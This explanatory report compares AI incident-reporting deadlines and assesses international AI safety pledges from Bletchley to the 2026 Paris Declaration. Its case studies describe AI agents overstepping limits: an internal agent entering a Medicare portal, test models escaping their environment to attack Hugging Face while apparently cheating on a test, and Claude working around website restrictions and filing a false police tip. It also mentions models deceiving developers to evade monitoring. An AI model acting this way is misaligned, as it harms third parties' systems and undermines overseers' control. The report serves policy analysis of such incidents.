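The table shows when the first report is due. The EU rows come from the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, which binds only the companies that sign it. The AI Act itself requires reports "without undue delay".

| Text | What counts | First report due | Who reports, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU Code of Practice** | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Developer to the AI Office |
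| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of a model's weights | 5 days | Same |
| | A death | 10 days | Same |
| | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | Same |
| **California, SB 53** | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Developer to the Office of Emergency Services, or in an emergency to a suitable authority |
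| **New York, RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | Close to California's definition | 72 hours | Developer to an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| **EU, GDPR** | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours | Organisation responsible for the data to its privacy regulator |
| **Australia, Privacy Act** | Data breach likely to cause serious harm | As soon as practicable, after up to 30 days to assess it | Organisation holding the data to the privacy regulator and the people affected |

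Under the EU Code, a developer must also send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

Three of the four parts of California's definition require harm: a death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk as the statute defines it. The fourth requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

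Tarnwell therefore has to report the Lyon incident to the AI Office by Saturday 6 March if it counts as a serious cybersecurity breach. Nothing is due in California or New York, because nobody was hurt. But if the agent had stayed on Tarnwell's own machines, switched off the software monitoring it and lied about doing so, California might require a report but the EU might not, because the EU's list mostly describes damage already done.

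The time limits also start at different moments. The EU Code counts from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and California counts from when the developer discovers the incident. The GDPR's 72 hours begin when the hospital learns of the breach. If Tarnwell warns the hospital at noon on Tuesday, the hospital has until noon on Friday. If Tarnwell tells nobody, the hospital may never learn of the breach, in which case its 72 hours never begin and nobody tells its patients. Data-breach laws rely on the victim to discover the intrusion and have few provisions for an intruder that knows more than the victim does.

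### The Medicare portal

The Medicare case is the best documented of the three from 2026, because almost 100 pages of emails and text messages were tabled in the Australian parliament. Information Age used them to reconstruct most of the dates below. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on the Guardian, is the source for the later contacts with OpenAI and with the signals directorate, Australia's cyber-intelligence agency.

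| Date in Canberra | What happened |
|---|---|
| **19 June** | An internal OpenAI agent enters the Medicare statistics portal (still 18 June in California) |
| **By 12 August** | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally |
| **10 September, 2.42 am** | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| **11 September, 2.12 pm** | The agency's security team sees the email |
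| **15 September** | The agency confirms the flaw and tells the signals directorate |
| **About 19 September** | The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| **22 September** | The agency first asks OpenAI for details |
| **24 September** | The breach is public, and the prime minister criticises OpenAI |

The prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI didn't notice the breach for the first 54 days, then knew about it for 29 days before telling Australia. The news then took nine days to get through the Australian government. A five-day deadline like the EU's would have brought OpenAI's report forward to 17 August and shortened the delay by 24 days, about a quarter, though better monitoring at OpenAI could have shortened it by more.

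The email went to an address meant for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but the agency took 12 days to accept. OpenAI could have used a faster route, the round-the-clock hotline that Australia's signals directorate runs for cyber incidents. It could also have raised the breach earlier that month, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister. Marles later said that Altman had not mentioned it.

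OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Wanting to be thorough was reasonable, but because of the delay, Services Australia ran a portal for almost a month with a flaw that OpenAI knew about.

No Australian law specifically required an AI developer to report such a breach. The data-breach scheme makes the organisation that holds personal information responsible for reporting, and OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent reached any. California's law didn't apply either, since nobody was hurt. OpenAI therefore fell short of the government's expectations, but it didn't clearly break a rule. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported that the prime minister complained the company had taken too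 long.

OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which describes the breach as "a new kind of cyber incident" and offers to help work out how developers and governments should disclose such events. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Pearlman (2026) noted Altman's absence in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Kwon promised immediate incident reporting from then on, according to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*, but this commitment is voluntary.

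The Australian prime minister's department (PM&C) also led a review of the government's own response. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* finds both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also finds that the government's procedures work well for malicious attacks but weren't designed for an incident of this kind. Officials weren't sure whether the breach was anything new, so they didn't consider its wider implications early on.

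On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. The recommendation on compulsory reporting with time limits is only that the government "consider" it, so headlines such as The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) slightly overstated it. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that it creates no duty and sets no start date. Ministers went further by announcing a new AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). They plan to introduce legislation in 2027.

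One of the recommendations is to protect companies that report incidents and near misses, with rules similar to Australia's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict how regulators may use what a company tells the cyber agencies. Another is to create a criminal offence for a developer whose model causes harm that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who wants executives to face criminal liability because the companies are so rich that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". But a company that fears prosecution has a reason to report as little as possible. The two recommendations can work together if the protection covers the report but not the conduct it describes, so that prosecutors can still bring a case using evidence they find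 elsewhere.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI confirmed the intrusion into Hugging Face in the week of 20 July. The intrusion led OpenAI to review its earlier training and evaluation runs, which is how it found the Medicare breach. Stan called the intrusion the first documented case of an agent escaping its test environment and attacking another company's live systems. The models were apparently trying to cheat on the test they were taking.

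Much less is publicly known about who knew what in this case than in the Australian one, because no parliament has obtained the emails. OpenAI and Hugging Face knew about the incident before the public did. The European lawmaker Brando Benifei said the EU found out from OpenAI's blog, and he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, 高 reports.

This time OpenAI had a duty to report, because the AI Act's rule on serious incidents already applied and OpenAI, as a signatory of the Code, had accepted the five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. If Benifei is right, several explanations are possible. OpenAI may have published within five days of discovering the intrusion, so its report was not yet late. It may have decided that the incident fell outside the definition, for instance because the models were still in testing or because nothing in the EU suffered serious harm.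 It may also have missed the deadline, or have reported without Benifei knowing. Reports to the AI Office are confidential, so an outsider can't tell which.

The Commission could not have fined OpenAI for failing to report the incident in July, because its enforcement powers began only on 2 August. Hugging Face may have had its own duty to report under the GDPR if the intruding models accessed Europeans' personal data.

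The intrusion led to more change than any reporting law had. It prompted OpenAI to search its old records and Anthropic to disclose intrusions by its own models. It also gave the Commission a specific case to ask about just as the Commission's powers took effect.

### Claude on government websites

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

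The people affected by an incident may judge it differently than the developer does. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it probably wasted little of anyone's time. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026).

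No deadline in the table clearly applied. A false tip that ends up in a spam folder isn't serious harm under the EU Code, and it falls far below California's threshold. If the duty were extended to every such case, a developer that runs billions of tests could overwhelm a regulator with trivial reports. It would be sensible for developers to tell the website's owner about every case within days, and to send the regulator a monthly count with details of only the worst. The police department would then have heard about its false tip in July or August, as soon as Anthropic found it, without anyone having to decide whether it was a "serious incident".

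That wouldn't have solved the larger problem of detection. In all three cases the evidence was in the developer's own records, but in two of them nobody looked at it for weeks.

### The Commission's questions

In November the European Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Uuk's summary of a report by the news site Rapporteur, it asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor.

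If the AI Act's reporting duty were working as intended, the Commission would already have a list of the serious incidents. Its first question suggests that the companies hadn't reported some of them, that their reports lacked detail, or that many incidents fell below the reporting threshold. By 16 October, OpenAI alone had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

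The question about monitoring may matter more in the long run, because every deadline in the table starts when someone notices a problem. If models become harder to monitor, a company could meet all its deadlines and still report incidents later and later after they happen. It also couldn't tell the Commission about incidents it never noticed.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has warned that incidents like the one at Hugging Face are often international and likely to recur. Uuk reports that she is pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

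### When the finding itself is dangerous

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The danger was that anyone who learned the method might be able to use it, although no agent had broken into anything.

The two companies told the US government first. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) names no algorithms and withholds the methods. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought their own switch to those standards forward to the first half of 2027.

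Other governments learned of the discovery later, from Washington. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that the US government had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use. That confirmation is useful to everyone else because it doesn't come from the companies or the companies' own government.

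In Australia, the owner of the damaged system should have heard first, and quickly. The cryptography had no single owner. Banks, hospitals and armies in every country use the same algorithms, and replacing them takes years. Security researchers normally tell the maker of a faulty product privately, allow a fixed period for repairs, often 90 days, and then publish. That practice suits a browser or a phone much better than an algorithm built into thousands of products.

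There are good reasons to tell a capable government first. It can check the result, order its own networks to switch, and warn allies through channels it already uses for secrets. Both companies are American, and telling a hundred governments at once would almost certainly have caused a leak.

But the NSA also breaks codes, and a flaw that a foreign ministry doesn't know about could let the agency read that ministry's messages. The agency has kept flaws secret before. It built a tool around one in Microsoft Windows, thieves published the tool in April 2017, and a month later criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted at least 80 hospital trusts in England. Microsoft had issued a fix two months before the attack, but many computers didn't have it. Western governments have raised the same worry about China, where a 2021 rule requires makers of software and network products to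 report flaws to the industry ministry within two days.

Telling one government first can also affect the research. According to a summary on Digg, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography work. The companies' statement announced no pause, though they restricted access to the findings. Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, argued for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Two companies reached such results separately, which supports her case against slowing research. It also means secrecy may not protect anyone for long, since a third developer may already be close.

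A country that isn't told which algorithm is weak loses time, mainly because it can't set priorities. Suppose a central bank in Nairobi has 400 systems that rely on four older algorithms, 100 on each, and can convert ten systems a month. If it knew that only one algorithm was weak, and which one, it could convert the vulnerable systems in ten months. Otherwise it must convert all 400, which takes 40 months, and the vulnerable ones may come last. In the meantime, a spy can record the bank's encrypted messages and keep them until a method of breaking the encryption becomes available.

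The companies did say which standards remain safe, and those standards are public and free to use. The bank can begin converting to them today, but it can't tell where to start or check for itself how urgent the work is.

When disclosure is dangerous, the first to know should be whoever can verify the finding and repair the most, and for American companies that will usually include the American government. Other countries' standards bodies and defensive cyber agencies could have come second and received the names of the affected algorithms without the method. That would have let them set priorities while revealing much less to an attacker. It would still have carried some risk, because a skilled mathematician could use an algorithm's name to work out where to look. A published date for releasing more information would at least show the countries left out that they won't have to wait indefinitely.

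### One channel or many

Tarnwell has users in a hundred countries, and its agents could cause an incident in any of them, but it can't keep a lawyer on call for each. With a single international channel, it would file one report in one format, and an official in Nairobi would receive the same warning as one in Paris. Staff at the centre could also see patterns that no single country would, such as the same model entering health agencies in five countries in one month.

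Nuclear accident reporting is one precedent. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, Sweden detected the radiation before the Soviet Union announced the accident. Within five months, governments had agreed on a convention that requires a state to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The convention places this duty on states, but a company is usually the first to know about an AI incident.

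A single channel has serious weaknesses too. The more governments that read a report, the more likely an unrepaired flaw is to leak. American companies would hesitate to describe a flaw to a body that includes China, and Chinese companies would hesitate to describe one to a body run from Washington. An international office couldn't repair a portal in Canberra or compel Tarnwell to hand over its logs. Nobody has set up such an office, though the open letter on AI enforcement that Uuk describes asks the EU to support a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board, which might one day fill that role. The shared alerts that six countries and ten companies promised in Paris in November have no deadlines.

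National channels have the authority and the technicians, but only help if the sender finds the right one. Australia, for example, had a working hotline, but OpenAI wrote to a public inbox. National channels also leave out countries with no AI law, where a developer may not know whom to tell.

A shared form and contact list would probably work better, with national authorities still receiving the reports. The common framework for reporting AI incidents that the OECD published in 2025 could serve as the form. Each government would name one contact available at all hours, and developers would send an early notice to the contact in every affected country at the same time as they notify their own government. They would then send sensitive details only to those who need them to fix the problem. The European Commission has proposed a single entry point, run by ENISA, for reporting several kinds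 of cyber and data incident, but legislators haven't agreed on it yet.

A list of incident contacts is only useful if somebody answers. OpenAI's email reached Services Australia at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, and nobody looked at it for almost 36 hours. Governments could check that contacts respond by sending each one a test message in the early hours of the morning and timing the reply.

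## Checking what international AI safety pledges have delivered

Since 2023, governments and developers have promised several times to test models, share warnings and report incidents. Most of these promises are voluntary, so no court will decide whether the signers kept them. Outsiders have to judge that from public evidence, such as dates, published documents and lists of signers.

### Six questions to ask about a pledge

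1. Who signed, and who did not? A promise about frontier models achieves little if the main frontier developers are missing.
2. What exactly did each signer promise? Anyone can check a promise to publish a document, but nobody can check a promise to "recognise the importance" of something.
3. By when? Without a date, a signer is never late.
4. Who checks? It could be a regulator, a hired auditor, outside researchers or nobody.
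5. What follows a breach? A signer may face a fine, bad publicity or nothing at all.
6. What did signers do that they would not have done anyway?

It is hardest to tell whether a pledge changed a company's behavior. Suppose a company called Tarnwell pledges to support outside testing. If it had already hired a firm to test its last two models and hires the same firm again, it has kept its promise, but the pledge has changed nothing. If it had always refused outside testers and let the first ones in a week before the deadline, that would be some evidence that the pledge had an effect. Comparing Tarnwell with a similar company that didn't sign would make the evidence stronger.

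### Bletchley, November 2023

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the EU. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to identify risks of shared concern, develop their own policies on them, support international research and meet again.

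Almost any government could keep those promises without changing its plans. Nobody had the job of checking compliance, and a breach had no consequences. The signers did meet again, and the summit led to the International AI Safety Report, which probably wouldn't exist in its present form otherwise. Britain's AI safety institute is weaker evidence that the summit had an effect, because it grew out of a taskforce the government had set up months earlier.

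At Bletchley, some governments and companies also agreed, in a separate text that China did not join, that governments should help test new models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not yet given Britain's institute access to their models before release. Later that year, the British and American institutes did test models before release, but by then they had negotiated with individual companies.

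### Seoul, May 2024

At the next summit, in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the following summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds.

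This is a much better pledge than Bletchley's, because an outsider can check whether the document exists. By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published one. Six of the original 16 signers had not: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

The dates suggest that the pledge made a difference. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the pledge cannot explain those. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs between 3 February 2025 and the opening of the Paris summit on 10 February, and four companies are unlikely to have chosen the same week by chance. xAI published only a draft. It promised a final version within three months but took six, and faced no penalty.

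The frameworks themselves were weak. In 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored all 12 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. SaferAI's criteria are stricter than the Seoul text, so a company with a low score hasn't necessarily broken its pledge. But companies generally failed to say at what level of capability they would pause development, which was one of the main things they had promised to do.

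In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March and published the first safety document on the model about three weeks later. The company replied that it was meeting its commitments. No official body was responsible for deciding who was right, so the dispute ended without a ruling.

Governments did worse than the companies. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU said in Seoul that they would work on shared risk thresholds and aimed to have proposals ready for the Paris summit. The summit did not agree on any thresholds.

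### A treaty and a questionnaire

The Council of Europe, a 46-member human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Unlike the other texts here, the convention can become binding law. The EU, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign. Countries that join must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must give people a way to complain. For private companies, each country can apply the convention's rules directly or address the risks another way. The convention exempts national security.

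Signing the Council of Europe's AI convention does not by itself bind a country to its duties. The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including three Council of Europe members, ratify it, and by the end of 2025 it had not reached that number. Even in force, it would rely on reports to a conference of the member states and would impose no fines on companies.

The G7's Hiroshima code for developers dates from October 2023, but for over a year companies had no standard way to show that they followed it. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework, a public questionnaire on how an organisation finds, tests for and reduces risks. Twenty organisations had answered by September 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Readers can now compare the answers, but the OECD doesn't verify them, and a company that stops answering loses only its place on the website.

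### Paris and New Delhi

France renamed the third summit the AI Action Summit and held it on 10 and 11 February 2025. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes the change as a shift from safety to AI adoption. US Vice President JD Vance told the audience, "I am not here to talk about AI safety." President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment in AI.

About 60 countries, including China, signed the Paris summit's closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Britain objected that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and didn't deal with harder questions of national security, while many observers attributed the American refusal partly to the statement's language on diversity and inclusion. The columnist Parmy Olson called the statement vague and wrote that it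 did almost nothing to make AI safer. Her criticism is fair if the test is whether the statement gave developers obligations with deadlines, because it gave them none.

India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Eighty-eight countries and organisations endorsed its declaration, this time including the United States and Britain as well as China. The declaration was voluntary and mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. Several developers also promised to share anonymised data on how people use their models and to improve testing in more languages. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published usage data five months earlier, so the first promise probably added little for them. The testing promise could add more, since safety research had long concentrated on English.

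The number of signers of the summit declarations rose from 29 at Bletchley to about 60 in Paris and 88 in New Delhi, while the texts covered dangerous models less and less. Diplomats often accept weaker terms to gain more signers, so a long list of signers is poor evidence of a strong pledge.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers frontier models in general, and its name uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to replace "artificial intelligence" with that term. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. The list does not include Microsoft or Amazon.

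The accord had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company should have | Date set in December |
|---|---|
| **Internal controls** that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour in training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
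| **An internal team** that checks whether the controls work and faults get fixed | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| **An independent outside auditor** or evaluator that assesses the controls | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| **An independent board committee** that receives reports from all of them and makes sure faults get fixed | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The controls should also stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had done earlier in the year. A national pledge therefore has effects worldwide. For example, if OpenAI keeps a test agent in California off the live internet, that protects a health portal in Canberra, even though Australia had no part in the accord.

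For a two-page text, the accord does well on the first three questions. Most of the largest American developers signed it, and its duties are fairly specific and now have dates. The date for the board committee is the weakest because the companies only "will aim to have" it meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company whose committee meets in March therefore won't have broken the commitment.

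The deadline for hiring auditors is firmer, but companies can meet it without achieving much. It fell 28 days after they agreed to it, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could comply by signing a contract on New Year's Eve, even if the auditor saw no logs until the summer. The company also chooses and pays the auditor. Outsiders will learn more from whether each company names its auditor, says which models and records the auditor can see, and publishes at least a summary of the findings.

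Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. The companies may still hesitate to break it, because the US government can pressure them in other ways. In June it had used an export order to cut off two of Anthropic's models. It is unclear whether it would use such powers against a company for not having an auditor.

It is too early to judge what the accord has added. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already signed the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for independent evaluation of the riskiest models and clear internal responsibility for risk. Meta had refused to sign it, so the accord may change more at Meta than at the other three companies.

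### The Paris Declaration

Six weeks later, on 9 November, Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The text they produced is called both the Paris Call and the Paris Declaration, and is unrelated to the 2025 summit statement.

#### Who signed

The lists of signers differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn and Black Forest Labs) and four research and civil-society groups. The list was still open, according to the declaration.

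Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published the next morning, lists nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It omits Sakana AI, leaving nine companies, and neither government explains why. News reports from 10 November still gave six countries and ten companies, so anyone who cites the number of signers should give the date of the list.

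The wording also differs in one place. The Dutch text and the host's own, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include "verification" among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian text omits it.

The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign the Paris Call, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord. Britain signed the Paris Call after refusing the 2025 Paris statement because it didn't address national security enough. The new text covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over a model.

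#### What they promised

Developers promise to:

- disclose what their models can do, their limits and their known risks;
- support testing by qualified independent evaluators;
- build ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use;
- work on a clear governance structure with independent oversight.

They also acknowledge the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, for instance by editing an open model's parameters so that it stops refusing requests, but this doesn't commit them to do anything about it.

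Governments promise to offer confidential channels for employees and others to report systemic risks without retaliation. They "recognize the need" for laws assigning responsibility for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, but don't promise to pass any.

Governments, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for testing models and managing their risks, and to sharing information about incidents. They also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their tests in a standard format and to create a public repository for these findings.

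#### The qualifying phrases

The promise to support outside testing has two escape clauses. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that has never allowed outside testing could say that refusing it is its existing practice. The promise to publish test results depends on who decides which findings are sensitive, but the text has no rule for this.

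The signers also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". This adds little to existing duties in the EU and requires nothing in countries whose authorities have not set or recognized any standards.

The signers call rapid alert systems essential, yet they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Many countries would also need to set up their own reporting arrangements first. According to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, at most seven of the 24 countries it covers (fewer than 30%) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

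The shutdown promise is the strongest. Its only qualifier is "within their control", which is reasonable because nobody can switch off a copy that someone else has downloaded. It also covers internal use, and the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was internal.

#### The criticism and the defence

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a Paris non-profit that advises on major AI risks, objected that the declaration has no means of enforcement, Stanciuc reports. The text sets no deadlines, penalties or shared limits on risk. In September 2025, CeSIA helped launch an appeal for an international agreement, by the end of 2026, on "red lines", meaning things no AI system should be allowed to do. CeSIA (2025) argued then that separate national efforts could not manage a technology without borders. The Paris text came out seven weeks before the appeal's deadline and contains no red lines.

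The signatories start from the same premise, writing that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Macron said that everyone present had made commitments on independent testing, sharing alerts and the responsibility of developers. Rival companies and several governments also back the text's shared list of tasks, which later agreements could make stricter. Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, accepts that leading researchers had been calling for measures like these, but questions how far they can work without the United States and China.

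CeSIA is right about the declaration's current text. The defence of the declaration depends on what signers do next, much of which will be visible. By November 2027, anyone will be able to check whether the public repository exists and has results from more than one country. Employees will know whether their government has opened a channel for them. If a developer that signed lets in outside testers for the first time, the declaration may deserve some credit, even with its escape clauses.

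### Proposals for something permanent

Several governments and the UN want an arrangement that lasts longer than a summit.

The UN resolution of August 2025 that created the scientific panel also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Unlike any of the summits, the Dialogue is open to every member state, but it can't bind any of them. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. No government is obliged to meet that deadline, and Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to press for it.

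China also favours the UN, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. The China-based World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) recommends a system centred on the UN and criticises export controls for reducing the scope for co-operation. Other governments may share that complaint but still hesitate to join a body hosted by one of the two leading AI powers, whether China or the United States.

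American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise is precise and comes from the two countries that matter most in AI. But neither side can inspect the other's command systems, and both may have intended to keep humans in charge anyway.

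Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries created in 2009 after the financial crisis. Mark Carney chaired that board for seven years before becoming Canada's prime minister. It monitors risks, writes standards and has its members review each other, but it can't fine anyone. If Canada's board worked the same way, there would be a body to check compliance, but the consequences of a breach would still be undecided.

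The EU began a new push for a global agreement after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Uuk, summarising the Financial Times, reports that the EU hopes a weaker Trump and voters' anger at technology companies will make an agreement more likely. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said working with Congress offered an opening but would take time. The hope may be premature, because Congress can pass laws and fund institutes but can't negotiate with other countries in the president's place.

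These efforts overlap but are not coordinated. On 21 September, leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI. France did not sign the appeal, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later, France hosted the Paris meeting, whose declaration praises what appears to be the same appeal.

### Do pledges become law, or delay it?

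Supporters of voluntary pledges argue that they tend to become law. A government can try out a duty with little effort, companies get used to it, and legislators then have a working model to copy. The safety framework is the best example. It began as a company policy at Anthropic in 2023 and became a promise in Seoul in May 2024. The EU included it in its Code in July 2025, and that September California made it a legal duty. New York followed. California can now fine a company for ignoring its own framework, which previously carried no penalty.

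The Seoul summit deserves only part of the credit for California's AI safety law. Three months before the summit, a state senator introduced a bill requiring written safety protocols, which the governor vetoed that autumn. A year later, he signed a bill that required less. By then about a dozen companies had published safety frameworks, which made it harder to argue that such a requirement was unworkable.

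In an older example from nuclear safety, the International Atomic Energy Agency issued voluntary guidelines in 1985 on warning other countries about radiation. It took the Chernobyl disaster to make governments act on them, and negotiators then used the guidelines as a starting point for a binding convention based on much the same idea.

Critics reply that a pledge lets a government appear active while it avoids passing a law. The White House accord partly fits that description. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, and that Trump said the companies should police themselves. Companies can also use one commitment to avoid another duty. OpenAI tried to do this in 2025, when it asked California to treat signing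 the EU's Code as compliance with the state's rules.

American privacy law shows how long such a delay can last. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission advised Congress against a law on online privacy because the industry was making progress in regulating itself. A year later it surveyed websites, found that only a fifth of a random sample had even partly adopted all four of its basic privacy practices, and asked Congress for a law. Congress has still not passed a general privacy law.

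Each argument holds for some pledges. The promises that became binding were specific enough to copy into a statute, and a legislature or a group of governments was willing to act. Even a specific promise can remain voluntary if the government that obtained it doesn't want a law.

The accord's promise of an outside auditor, which California's law doesn't require, will be a good test of the accord. Its signers accepted that it may eventually make sense to write such measures into law. The accord will have worked as its supporters hope if Congress does that in 2027, but the critics will have been right if the administration or a company instead cites the accord as a reason to override California's law.

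### The pledges compared

The last column lists only results that probably would not have come about otherwise.

| Pledge | Who signed, and who did not | Main promise | Deadline | Who checks | After a breach | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley Declaration**, 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU; no companies | Identify risks, support research, meet again | None, apart from the next summits | Nobody | Nothing | International AI Safety Report |
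| **Seoul commitments**, 2024 | 20 companies, few of them Chinese | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds | February 2025 | Outside researchers, unofficially | Bad publicity | Several frameworks, and a model for later laws |
| **Council of Europe convention**, 2024 | EU, UK, US and others; not China | Keep the use of AI consistent with human rights | None until it takes effect | Conference of member states, once in force | Diplomatic pressure; no fines | Nothing clear yet |
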